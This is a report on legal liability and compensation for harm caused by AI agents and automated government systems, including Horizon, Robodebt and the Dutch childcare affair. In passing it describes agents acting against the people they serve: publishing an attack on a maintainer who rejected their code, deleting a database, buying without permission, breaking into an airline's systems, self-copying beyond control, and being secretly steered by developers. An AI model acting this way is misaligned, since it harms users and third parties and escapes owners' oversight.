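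The same update disrupted United Airlines, which claimed on its cyber insurance. United says that every insurer on the policy paid except Homesite, whose share was $5 million (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). Homesite thinks United would be recovering the same loss twice (Romero, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, 2026). Lord Denning had roughly this kind of insurance in mind for power cuts, and it seems to have compensated United much faster than a lawsuit would have.

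### Exposed data and false labels

A data leak may cost its victims no money, so courts must decide whether they have suffered a loss that should be compensated. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had checked people against a US government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers using only their first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because he had been flagged.

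Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with misleading alerts in their files. The US Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages for the alerts in federal court. It held that the other 6,332 had not suffered a concrete harm. The majority compared their alerts to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. The court said that a risk of future harm might justify an injunction but was not enough by itself for damages.

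Suppose a landlord's AI agent wrongly labels 5,000 applicants as likely fraudsters and sends 300 of the labels to other landlords. Under *TransUnion*, those 300 applicants have a much better claim than the rest. Some of the other 4,700 might be able to sue in state court, since the ruling limits only federal courts, but people rarely sue over a label they have never seen.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Google had tracked iPhone users without their consent in 2011 and 2012, and Richard Lloyd brought a claim on behalf of more than four million of them. He suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion, for their loss of control over their data. The court held that the Data Protection Act 1998 required proof that each person had suffered financial loss or distress. Proving this for each person would cost far more than most of them could win.

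Lloyd's case concerned an old statute, and British courts have since been more generous to claimants under its replacement. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator posted members' statements to out-of-date addresses. The Court of Appeal held that the members could claim for a well-founded fear of misuse without proving that anyone had opened the envelopes.

EU law is more open to claims for distress and other non-material damage, though it still requires proof. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for such damage, and the EU's Court of Justice has worked out its limits case by case:

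- In 2023 it considered an Austrian man whom the postal service's algorithm had linked to a far-right party. A breach of the GDPR is not enough by itself, the court held, but the resulting upset does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.
- Later that year, after hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax authority, it held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.
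- In 2024 it ruled on a German shop that had handed a customer's papers to the wrong person and got them back within about half an hour. If nobody had read the papers, a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough.
- In 2025 it considered a bank employee who had sent a message about a job applicant's salary to one of the applicant's acquaintances. Fear or annoyance can count if the applicant proves it, and an order not to repeat the disclosure does not reduce the compensation.

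An AI agent could easily make the bank employee's mistake. In Europe the applicant would have a fair chance of winning some money, but probably not much. In January 2025 the EU's General Court awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully sent his IP address to the United States.

No payment would make the acquaintance forget the salary. The applicant may have to work with that person again, or negotiate with an employer who has heard the figure. Someone with a more sensitive secret, such as an HIV diagnosis, may have wanted above all to decide who knew. Compensation can acknowledge the loss of that choice, but the same people will still know.

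Businesses face a similar problem because the law generally protects a trade secret only while it remains secret. If an agent posts a company's recipe on a public website, the company may have a claim against whoever was responsible for the agent, but it could lose the right to stop competitors from using the recipe. A court can estimate what the recipe was worth because businesses buy and license recipes, but it has no comparable way to value a diagnosis.

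### Reputation, discrimination and distress

The law compensates for damage to a reputation, but not for every unfair attack. In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a popular piece of free software, of prejudice against AI after he rejected the agent's code. Harsh opinions are often not defamatory, and in England a claimant must also show serious harm to their reputation, which for a company means serious financial loss.

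A court may also award nothing for a false statement that nobody believed. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was false and never published it. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had suffered no actual damage.

Discrimination law is more generous in some respects, since it often compensates people for injured feelings as well as lost wages. For claims filed in England and Wales from April 2025, the guideline awards for injured feelings ranged from £1,200 to £60,700 in all but exceptional cases. The main US statute on job discrimination caps combined damages for distress and punishment at between $50,000 and $300,000, depending on the employer's size. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the US Supreme Court refused any damages for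 emotional distress under two other anti-discrimination laws, in a case where a physiotherapy clinic had refused to provide a sign-language interpreter for a deaf and legally blind woman. If a clinic's AI booking agent refused the same request today, she could face the same obstacle.

A job that someone might not have got anyway is also hard to value. If an agent wrongly rejects one of 20 equally strong applicants, that person has lost a 5 percent chance of getting the job. English courts can sometimes award damages for a lost chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an actress who missed her interview in a contest with 50 finalists and 12 prizes received £100. But a rejected applicant would first have to find out that the agent had made a mistake.

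Outside these areas, the law often does not compensate ordinary distress. In an English negligence claim, someone with no physical injury usually needs a recognised psychiatric illness, and even that may not be enough. So a family whose hopes rose because of the fake Philadelphia murder tip would probably have had no claim. Contracts meant to provide enjoyment are an exception. In *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1973), a solicitor received £125 for a miserable skiing holiday that had cost about £63. A couple whose paid wedding-planning agent cancelled the venue could make a similar claim.

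### What the EU's new product rules leave out

Directive 2024/2853 extends the EU's rules on defective products to software, including AI, for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable to individuals, who still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Manufacturers can't exclude or limit that liability by contract, so the caps described above would not protect them.

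The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to psychological health, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes the defective product itself and property used only for work. Each country decides whether its law compensates non-material losses that result from the covered damage, such as pain.

| Agent error | Does the directive apply? |
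|---|---|
| A household robot breaks a visitor's arm | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's only photographs | Yes, though payment for sentimental value depends on national law |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | No, because only individuals can claim and the data was for work |
| An agent sends €2,000 to the wrong person | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An agent publishes someone's medical file | Only if the person suffers a medically recognised psychological injury |
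| An agent rejects a job applicant because of their race | Only if the applicant suffers such an injury |

According to the directive's introduction, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability. Victims can still claim under other laws, such as the GDPR, if they meet those laws' conditions. The directive therefore leaves out much of what office agents do, since they mostly handle money, messages and business records. It is much more useful to someone injured by a robot.

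The rule on data is stricter than the rule on property. A laptop used for both work and leisure counts as property, but data used even partly for work is excluded. The drafters wanted to avoid too many lawsuits. They also noted that a deletion may cause no material loss if the owner can restore the data from a backup for free.

Suppose a freelance photographer's AI agent malfunctions, overheats her laptop and erases her pictures. She could claim for the laptop if she used it to watch films as well as for work. She could also claim for holiday pictures she kept for herself, but not for any she had put in her professional portfolio.

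## Who has to pay, and will the money be there?

Even if the law recognises a loss, the victim gets paid only if they can show who is liable and if that defendant can afford to pay. Defendants are most likely to run short of money when a small business runs an agent that harms many people at once.

Suppose a two-person company uses an AI agent to control the heating in 40 shops. During a cold snap, the agent misreads a weather feed and turns all the heating off overnight. Pipes burst, causing $75,000 of damage at each shop and $3 million in total. The damage is to the shops' own property, so the limits on claims for purely financial loss don't apply.

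### Dividing the blame

The heating company is the obvious defendant, because it chose the agent and gave it control of the boilers. The shops might also sue the model's developer or the cloud company that hosted the model. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

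Open models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder to divide the blame. The developer may never have heard of the heating company, which may have removed the model's safeguards. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. A patient harmed there would have a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would owe anything.

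Defendants may also blame the victim. Suppose one shopkeeper ignored a text message warning that the shop was getting cold. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts US states' rules on shared fault into four main groups. The table shows what the shopkeeper would receive under each for the $75,000 loss.

| Rule | Where it applies | Shopkeeper 10% at fault | 50% at fault | 60% at fault |
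|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the claim | 4 states and Washington, DC | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault only reduces the award | 12 states | $67,500 | $37,500 | $30,000 |
| Fault of 50% or more bars the claim | 10 states | $67,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault of 51% or more bars the claim | 23 states | $67,500 | $37,500 | $0 |

Haykel worries that developers could use these rules against people who run agents themselves. The journalist whose agent bought the $31 eggs had logged it into an online grocery account, giving it access to the payment details. OpenAI had designed the agent to ask before buying anything, but in Virginia a negligence claim would still fail if the court found the journalist even 1 percent at fault. The rules are less of a risk for bystanders, who have usually done nothing wrong.

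### Is existing law enough?

Some scholars think the law needs only adjustments. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article by Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, who argues that AI raises distinctive liability problems only in certain cases, such as very complex systems. Herbosch would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle, for which a manufacturer can be strictly liable. He also compares the difficulty of proving causation to that in medical malpractice cases, where courts regularly decide whether the doctor or the illness caused the harm.

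Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to make AI developers strictly liable if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model. Carelessness is difficult to show while the industry has few settled practices to compare a company against.

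Negligence law suits the burst pipes case fairly well. A careful company would probably have set a minimum temperature that the agent couldn't override, and a judge can see that without knowing how the model works. But in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. If the company had set a minimum temperature and the agent had found an unexpected way around it, the shops might have to pay for the damage themselves.

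The gap is wider when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue, but it requires proof of intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, points out that intent is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own.

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to find a cheap flight and it breaks into an airline's booking system, which neither its user nor its developer intended. If a travel company's employee had done this at work, the company might have been liable for the employee's wrong. But an agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong for which someone else could be liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do such things and "no one could be liable under current law".

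The airline could still sue for negligence, but it would have to prove carelessness and might not be able to recover a purely financial loss. Herbosch's view therefore seems more persuasive for burst pipes than for break-ins. The gap also matters more because the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would extend liability, though.

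The law may also leave a gap when developers influence agents that other people use. A developer could set a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer, without the user seeing the instruction. Christina Lee of the University of San Diego calls such developers "shadow principals". As The Regulatory Review describes her argument, the law on people who act for others gives courts no clear basis for holding these developers to the duties that would protect the user.

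### Proving what went wrong

Most of the evidence that the shops need to prove negligence belongs to the companies they are suing.

Logs can show what the agent did, when, on whose instructions and with what permissions. In the heating case, they would show the weather reading and the command sent to each boiler, and they would rule out a power cut. They are much less useful for showing why the model misread the feed or whether the developer had tested it properly. Running the model again may not help either, because it might read the feed correctly the second time.

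Claimants don't always need to explain the model's mistake. Lior gave Axios the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A court could reasonably infer fault from that without access to the car's data.

This idea dates back at least to *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man walking past. He couldn't say what had gone wrong inside, but the court held that barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. The same reasoning would help a shop whose heating went off in a frost.

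The inference is weaker for mistakes that agents make even when everyone is careful. Lia and Dipta found that some of the strongest models still mishandle payments that return an unclear error. A duplicate payment is therefore poor evidence that the developer was careless, though it may suggest the deployer should have added a check.

Lawmakers can also make the defendant do more of the proving. Haykel suggests that courts should presume a developer is liable, unless the developer proves otherwise, if the claimant shows that the agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The EU's new product liability directive has similar rules. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows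 that a defect is likely. The directive's rules help only with the kinds of damage it covers.

### When the defendant can't pay

Suppose the 40 shops prove their case and win $3 million. The heating company has no insurance and $60,000 in assets, of which $40,000 is security for a bank loan. The bank takes its $40,000 first. That leaves $20,000, or $500 for each shop, less than one cent per dollar of damage.

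Lawyers call a defendant like this judgment-proof because it doesn't have the money to pay a court judgment. If the business is a limited company, its two owners will usually keep their own homes and savings. Having so little to lose may also make them less careful.

The shops would then look for a richer defendant. Suppose the court finds the developer 30 percent responsible and the heating company 70 percent. English law generally lets each shop collect the full $75,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover the heating company's share. Many US states limit at least some defendants to their own share. Under such a limit, the developer would pay each shop $22,500, and the shop would bear almost all of the rest. Florida mostly has this limit, so Tesla was liable for only 33 percent of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*.

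Many of the shops would claim on their own property insurance first. That could pay for most of the damage to be repaired within weeks, but it would leave their insurers with the claim against a company that has no assets.

### What insurers will cover

If the heating company had a $5 million liability policy that covered the accident, all 40 shops could recover in full. But in 2026, many businesses can't be sure whether their policies cover an AI agent's mistakes.

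*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the risk from agents falls under "silent coverage", where an older policy neither lists AI as a covered risk nor excludes it, and the insurer has not charged for it. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and so has an interest in the subject, but people from several other insurers contributed.

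Insurers have started to remove that ambiguity, often by refusing cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm from generative AI by adding standard wording from the company Verisk to general liability policies, the kind a business would normally expect to pay for burst pipes. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

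Reports differ on how widely insurers are excluding AI. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to insurers, said that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. Both could be right, since Claims Journal looked only at cyber insurance.

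Cyber policies may still not pay for an agent's mistake. Most are written for security events, such as a hacker breaking in or an employee stealing data. An agent can cause a loss using only the access its owner gave it, as the heating agent did. Claims Journal reports that if an agent is working as designed, some insurers may not treat its costly decision as a cyber event.

A few companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues list a policy from Armilla with a $25 million limit and one from AIUC, Trout's employer, with a $50 million limit that depends on an audit. Either would easily cover the shops. But they relied on public descriptions of the policies, and the contracts may cover less.

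Trout and colleagues found no policy that protects insurers against one model's failure causing losses for many customers at once. They report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will almost never have more than 20. If the losses all depend on the same model, the insurer might have no claims for decades and then owe $1 billion in a single year. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer and leave its customers' victims unpaid.

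The largest disasters are mostly uninsured. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to exclusions for war-like acts and nuclear harm, and to per-claim limits far below a policy's overall limit. Trout and colleagues discuss a catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage, 2,000 times AIUC's limit.

### Setting money aside in advance

Lawmakers or the parties to a deal can require someone to secure the money before an agent starts work.

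| Arrangement | What it pays for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Covered losses, up to the required minimum | Larger losses, and often those caused by people who ignore the rule |
| Bond or collateral | Losses up to the amount posted | Anything above that amount |
| Escrow | A refund of the fee if the job fails | Damage the agent does along the way |
| No-fault fund | Listed harms, without proof of fault | Unlisted harms, and often part of the loss |
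| Nuclear-style pool | Very large accidents, up to a cap | Anything above the cap |

Car insurance shows how much a victim's compensation can depend on the minimum cover the law requires. California requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of cover for each person they injure, which a few days in hospital can use up. The UK requires unlimited cover for injuries. Under its law for self-driving cars, the insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. This would suit AI agents well, because the victim would not have to work out which company's software had failed. But police can use a car's number plate to check whether it is insured, and nothing similar exists for most agents.

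#### Escrow and collateral

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a system that combines holding an agent's fee in escrow with collateral and insurance. In its example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The $2 fee goes into escrow, the user pays an insurer a $0.20 premium, and the agent's provider posts $1 as collateral. If the agent loses the whole $10 and the policy covers it, $1 comes from the collateral and $9 from the insurer. At that price, the insurer loses money if more than about one trade in 45 fails this way.

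Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which agents failed 15 percent of the time on average. When the insurer charged only its expected losses, users lost 61 percent less than they would have without the system, but the insurer went broke. When it charged twice as much, fewer users bought cover and their losses fell by only 24 percent. The failure rates were invented, so the simulation shows how the parts interact but can't predict what real users would save.

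Payouts under the standard are capped at the policy's limit, and a user who declines the insurance bears the whole loss of their own money. The standard doesn't yet handle harms without an agreed price, such as lost privacy. It protects the people who made the deal, so it would do little for someone like the gym-goer who lost a place on the waiting list.

#### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays victims whether or not anyone was careless. Haykel's main example is the US programme for people injured by vaccines, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A small tax on each dose funds it. In return for having less to prove, victims accept limits that Congress set in 1986. The programme pays at most $250,000 for pain and a fixed $250,000 for a death.

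An oil spill fund can pay victims when the polluter won't, then pursue the polluter for the money. This seems a better model for AI agents, because victims get paid quickly and the company responsible is still liable for the cost.

Agents would be harder to cover than vaccines or oil. The harm they cause ranges from lost files to broken bones, and nobody has enough data to set how much each developer should contribute. If joining were voluntary, Haykel notes, the safest developers might stay out to avoid paying for harm caused by others. Tran adds that governments may struggle to justify spending public money on the risks of a private technology whose public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines.

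#### The nuclear model

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when insurers were unwilling to cover the full risk of a reactor accident. The Act now secures money in two layers:

1. The operator of each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of every large reactor in the country must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. They pay this in yearly instalments and only after an accident.

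With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion, and the Act caps the industry's liability at that amount. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any further losses, but victims have no guarantee of being paid for them. After a serious accident, operators give up the defence that they took reasonable care.

The first layer was enough to cover the worst American accident so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the industry has never had to use the second layer. But the cap could easily be too low for a worse accident. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since 2011, several times the American limit.

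Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could form a mutual insurer for the most extreme risks, possibly with government support. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than nuclear reactors, and five developers would each have to promise $3.2 billion to match the nuclear industry's $16 billion. They might also be least able to pay just after an AI disaster, when investors could be abandoning the industry. And while a reactor needs a licence, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run an open model without joining a pool.

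### Agents without an owner

All of these arrangements become harder to use if nobody knows who is behind an agent. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. Lopez points out that the state could sue because it knew whose agents were involved (*The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, 2026). Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays the rent from a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls. Nobody has documented such a case, but Lopez thinks current technology would allow it.

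Even that agent would once have had an owner. Someone who launched it carelessly could still be liable after losing control of it, much as a keeper can be liable for an animal that escapes, but they may be hard to find. In November 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software, launched the Agent Name Service to help people trace agents to whoever runs them. It should help with ordinary businesses that want customers to trust their agents, but someone who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to register.

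The money in the agent's own wallet could in principle be used to compensate its victims, but a court may have no way to make the agent hand it over. The server company could at least switch the agent off once it knew about the problem, which would limit further harm but not compensate anyone for the harm already done.

Drivers who flee after a crash create a similar problem. UK motor insurers must fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. AI developers and cloud companies could fund a body like this for harm caused by agents. It would need strict rules on evidence, because a business that had deleted its own database could blame an agent that nobody can find.

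## How well have victims of automated decisions been repaid at scale?

No compensation scheme for victims of AI agents has finished yet. The closest precedents are in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, where governments tried to repay thousands of people harmed by automated systems. They were fairly good at returning money they had wrongly collected, but much slower to pay for the damage that followed, some of which could not be repaired.

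The systems in these three cases were an accounting program, a formula for averaging income and a model that picked out benefit claims for checking, all far simpler than AI agents. The software was only partly to blame, because officials kept the errors going for years after people complained. The cases therefore help show what repairing mass harm from agents would involve, but they are a poor guide to how often agents will cause it.

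### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office made the postmasters who ran the branches pay for them, and prosecuted many of the postmasters for theft or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that the system could show false losses, and that a number of Post Office employees knew or should have known.

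The inquiry estimated that courts had convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted, and the Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters.

A group of about 555 claimants sued and settled for £57.75 million in 2019, but the inquiry found that they received little compared with what they had lost. The Post Office and the government then set up separate schemes for postmasters with false shortfalls, for people with overturned convictions and for the group that had sued. Most claimants can now choose between an individual assessment and a fixed sum of £75,000, or £600,000 if they were wrongly convicted.

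By the end of July 2026, the Post Office Horizon redress schemes had paid £1.67 billion to more than 13,300 claimants, an average of about £125,000 each, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Nina Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) reported in October that 87 percent of claims had been settled.

The shortfall scheme opened in May 2020, more than 20 years after the first installations, and by December it had paid nobody. Of the claims it received by November 2020, 314 were still unresolved in January 2025. People who were wrongly prosecuted can still apply until summer 2027.

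The schemes could return the money that postmasters had paid for false shortfalls, and courts and Parliament could quash convictions, but nobody could give back time in prison. Many postmasters had also lost businesses, gone bankrupt or been shunned by their neighbours, and some died before their convictions were quashed or their claims settled. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry could not establish the cause of each death, but it considered the link a real possibility.

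### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government used a system that became known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the system used tax records that often covered a whole year. It spread the income evenly across the period each record covered.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Robodebt would divide the year's A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and count the student as having earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. Unless the student could prove otherwise, the government would demand repayment, even though the student had correctly reported earning nothing.

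According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Government lawyers raised concerns in 2014 about income averaging, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected the method while Robodebt was running.

Repayment came in three stages. The government paid most of the refunds in late 2020. A class action settlement of A$112 million followed in 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* compares those payments to the interest people could have earned on the money. A public inquiry then released thousands of documents suggesting that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were reckless about whether it was. Two victims challenged the first settlement, and in June 2026 Justice Beach of the Federal Court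 approved a second one, with another A$475 million in compensation.

Victims who paid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 from the new settlement. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they paid, can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them other loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which pays up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm, up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury, and uncapped amounts for further financial loss.

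The law firm running the settlement expects to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Mid-2028 will be 13 years after the scheme began.

The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some victims went without food and others took their own lives. If a false debt contributed to someone's death, the estate can claim funeral costs and some of the losses the person suffered while alive. Bereaved relatives can claim for their own suffering only if they developed a recognised psychiatric illness. Beach wrote of suffering "for which no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

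### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which childcare benefit claims staff should check. The model used foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then often demanded a whole year's benefits back over a small error, such as a missing signature, and wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. Some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

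About 69,500 parents had applied for compensation by the end of 2023, according to a progress report on the official publications site Officiële Bekendmakingen. Not all of them were victims. Parents who passed a first check received €30,000, and officials then assessed each case in full.

About 60 percent of recognised victims received only the €30,000 minimum after the full assessment, according to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The average across all recognised victims was about €40,400, so the other 40 percent received an average of about €56,000. The government had paid more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Dividing that by the overall average gives about 42,000 victims.

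The government promised the €30,000 payments in December 2020 and took until the end of 2025 to assess nearly everyone. Some parents were still claiming for additional damage then, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). In *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ergin and Palmen, 2025), Ergin, a member of parliament, said that thousands of victims were still waiting, in poverty or struggling with their mental health. Palmen, the responsible minister, replied that every victim had received €30,000.

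Money also could not make up for the time families spent apart. An official count in 2022 found that authorities had taken more than 1,600 children of victims into care between 2015 and 2021. The benefits affair may not have caused every placement, since some of the families had other problems. Where debt did help break up a family, the most anyone could do was bring the child home, often after years away.

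### Errors that look like someone else's fault

Postmasters started complaining almost as soon as Horizon was installed. The Post Office assumed its system was right and the postmasters were careless or dishonest. Australian officials had likewise received complaints, tribunal decisions and legal advice. The public inquiry into Robodebt, which Beach quotes, concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme in early 2017, nearly three years before it did.

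The PocketOS deletion was obvious by the next morning and nobody disputed it, since a missing database looks like a computer fault. These errors are harder to recognise because a false shortfall looks like theft and a false debt looks like a dishonest benefit claim. An AI agent that wrongly accused people of fraud could therefore do damage for much longer than one that deleted files, especially if its accusations were usually right.

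The victims also had to disprove the accusations. A postmaster needed records held by the Post Office or Fujitsu, and someone accused under Robodebt might need payslips from a job they had left years earlier.

Many then faced the same difficulty when they claimed compensation. In the Horizon shortfall scheme, the government did not pay for legal advice until a claimant had received an offer, and only 9 percent of claimants surveyed had obtained any before claiming. Lawyers gave the inquiry examples of offers that rose by more than £100,000 after the claimant rejected the first. A claimant without a lawyer might easily have accepted the lower figure.

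Under the Robodebt settlement, claimants must support claims of psychiatric injury with material from a medical practitioner (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). One victim objected that many people had no records because they had been too poor to see a doctor at the time. Beach expected the administrators to be sensible about missing documents. Such flexibility may help someone who has lost a payslip, but diagnosing a person's mental state from eight years ago is harder.

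Missing evidence also helps explain why the first settlements were so small. Robodebt's victims accepted A$112 million before they saw the documents that strengthened their case, and later obtained more than four times as much. An early settlement with the company behind an AI agent could be small for the same reason if the company held the logs and test results.

### Fixed sums or individual assessment

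Assessing each person's losses comes closest to making them whole, but it is slow and expensive. The table combines the cost of running each Horizon scheme with the professional fees paid for claimants, using *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). It excludes the pay of civil servants and Post Office staff.

| Horizon scheme | Legal and professional fees | Fees per claim | Fees compared with compensation paid |
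|---|---|---|---|
| False shortfalls | £98.7 million | About £7,000 | 10% |
| Original group, if not convicted | £30.3 million | About £62,000 | 13% |
| Convictions overturned by courts (closed 2025) | £24.5 million | About £221,000 | 36% |
| Convictions quashed by Parliament | £18.4 million | About £35,000 | 6% |

The two conviction schemes differed greatly, even though their claimants had suffered similar wrongs. In the older scheme, lawyers spent about two years arguing over individual claims before the government introduced the £600,000 offer in September 2023. The newer scheme had the offer from the start, and by mid-2025 nobody in it had asked for an assessment. The comparison is a little unfair to the older scheme, which also had to work out how to value a wrongful conviction.

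Fixed sums sped up the shortfall scheme too. It had settled 2,424 claims by July 2024, more than four years after it opened, and a total of 12,260 two years later. The inquiry concluded that without fixed sums, the Post Office and the government would still have been many years from paying everyone.

But a single sum overpays some people and underpays others. When the £75,000 offer arrived, about three-quarters of those who had already settled became entitled to a top-up. The inquiry suspected both that the earlier assessments had been too low and that the new offer was generous, but leaned towards the view that many people had now received more than they were owed. It also doubted that the roughly 5,000 people who came forward after July 2024 had lost close to £75,000 each.

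Overpaying can still save money. In the scheme for the original group, compensating someone for a £20,000 loss would cost £82,000 including average fees, compared with £75,000 for the fixed sum. The saving disappears if the offer attracts thousands of people with small losses who would not otherwise have claimed, as seems to have happened in the shortfall scheme.

People with large losses are a bigger worry. Someone who had lost £300,000 needed an assessment, but until at least mid-2025, anyone who chose one in the shortfall scheme permanently gave up the £75,000 fixed sum. The inquiry recommended letting claimants take the fixed sum instead for up to three months after a first assessed offer. It also feared that the growing bill for fixed sums would make officials less generous with larger claims.

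Assessing every claim in detail makes even less sense when most payments are small. The Australian government will pay up to A$60 million to administer the Robodebt settlement, or up to about A$480 for each of the roughly 125,000 people who registered. That is more than a quarter of the larger fixed payment. Detailed assessment could have cost more than many of the claims were worth.

### What waiting does to a claim

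Courts usually treat a late payment as a loss of interest, as in the earlier example of the invoice paid twice. Interest is a reasonable measure for a business that can borrow while it waits, but a poor one for someone who skipped meals because the government had taken their money, or for a postmaster who was declared bankrupt and could not borrow.

Delay can also reduce what victims receive. The inquiry noted that people may accept a low offer because they are worn down or urgently need money to avoid financial ruin. One claimant with an overturned conviction took the fixed sum because they could not face the time an assessment would take. An insurer or company can usually wait much longer than an injured person, so a slow process favours the side that owes the money, even if nobody delays on purpose.

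Horizon compensation was delayed partly because the schemes were designed one at a time. In 2020 the Post Office and the government expected a few hundred modest claims to the shortfall scheme, but received more than 2,400 by November. The inquiry thought a single scheme for everyone would have been faster. It recommended a permanent public body to run compensation schemes, so that officials would not have to start from scratch after the next scandal.

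Interim payments are a simpler remedy. From 2021, people whose Horizon convictions had been overturned received money promptly while their full claims continued. By October 2024, all 111 eligible people had settled or received at least £200,000. The Dutch €30,000 payments served much the same purpose. A fund for victims of AI agents could also pay an undisputed part of each claim at once and resolve the rest later.

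### Where large schemes have worked

The best argument for large repayment schemes is that they have returned money to far more people than lawsuits would have. Few of Robodebt's victims could have sued over their own debts, which averaged about A$4,000. The government had records of who had paid and how much, so it could make most refunds within about a year of ending Robodebt. A bank or an online shop could use its records in the same way if its agent overcharged a million customers.

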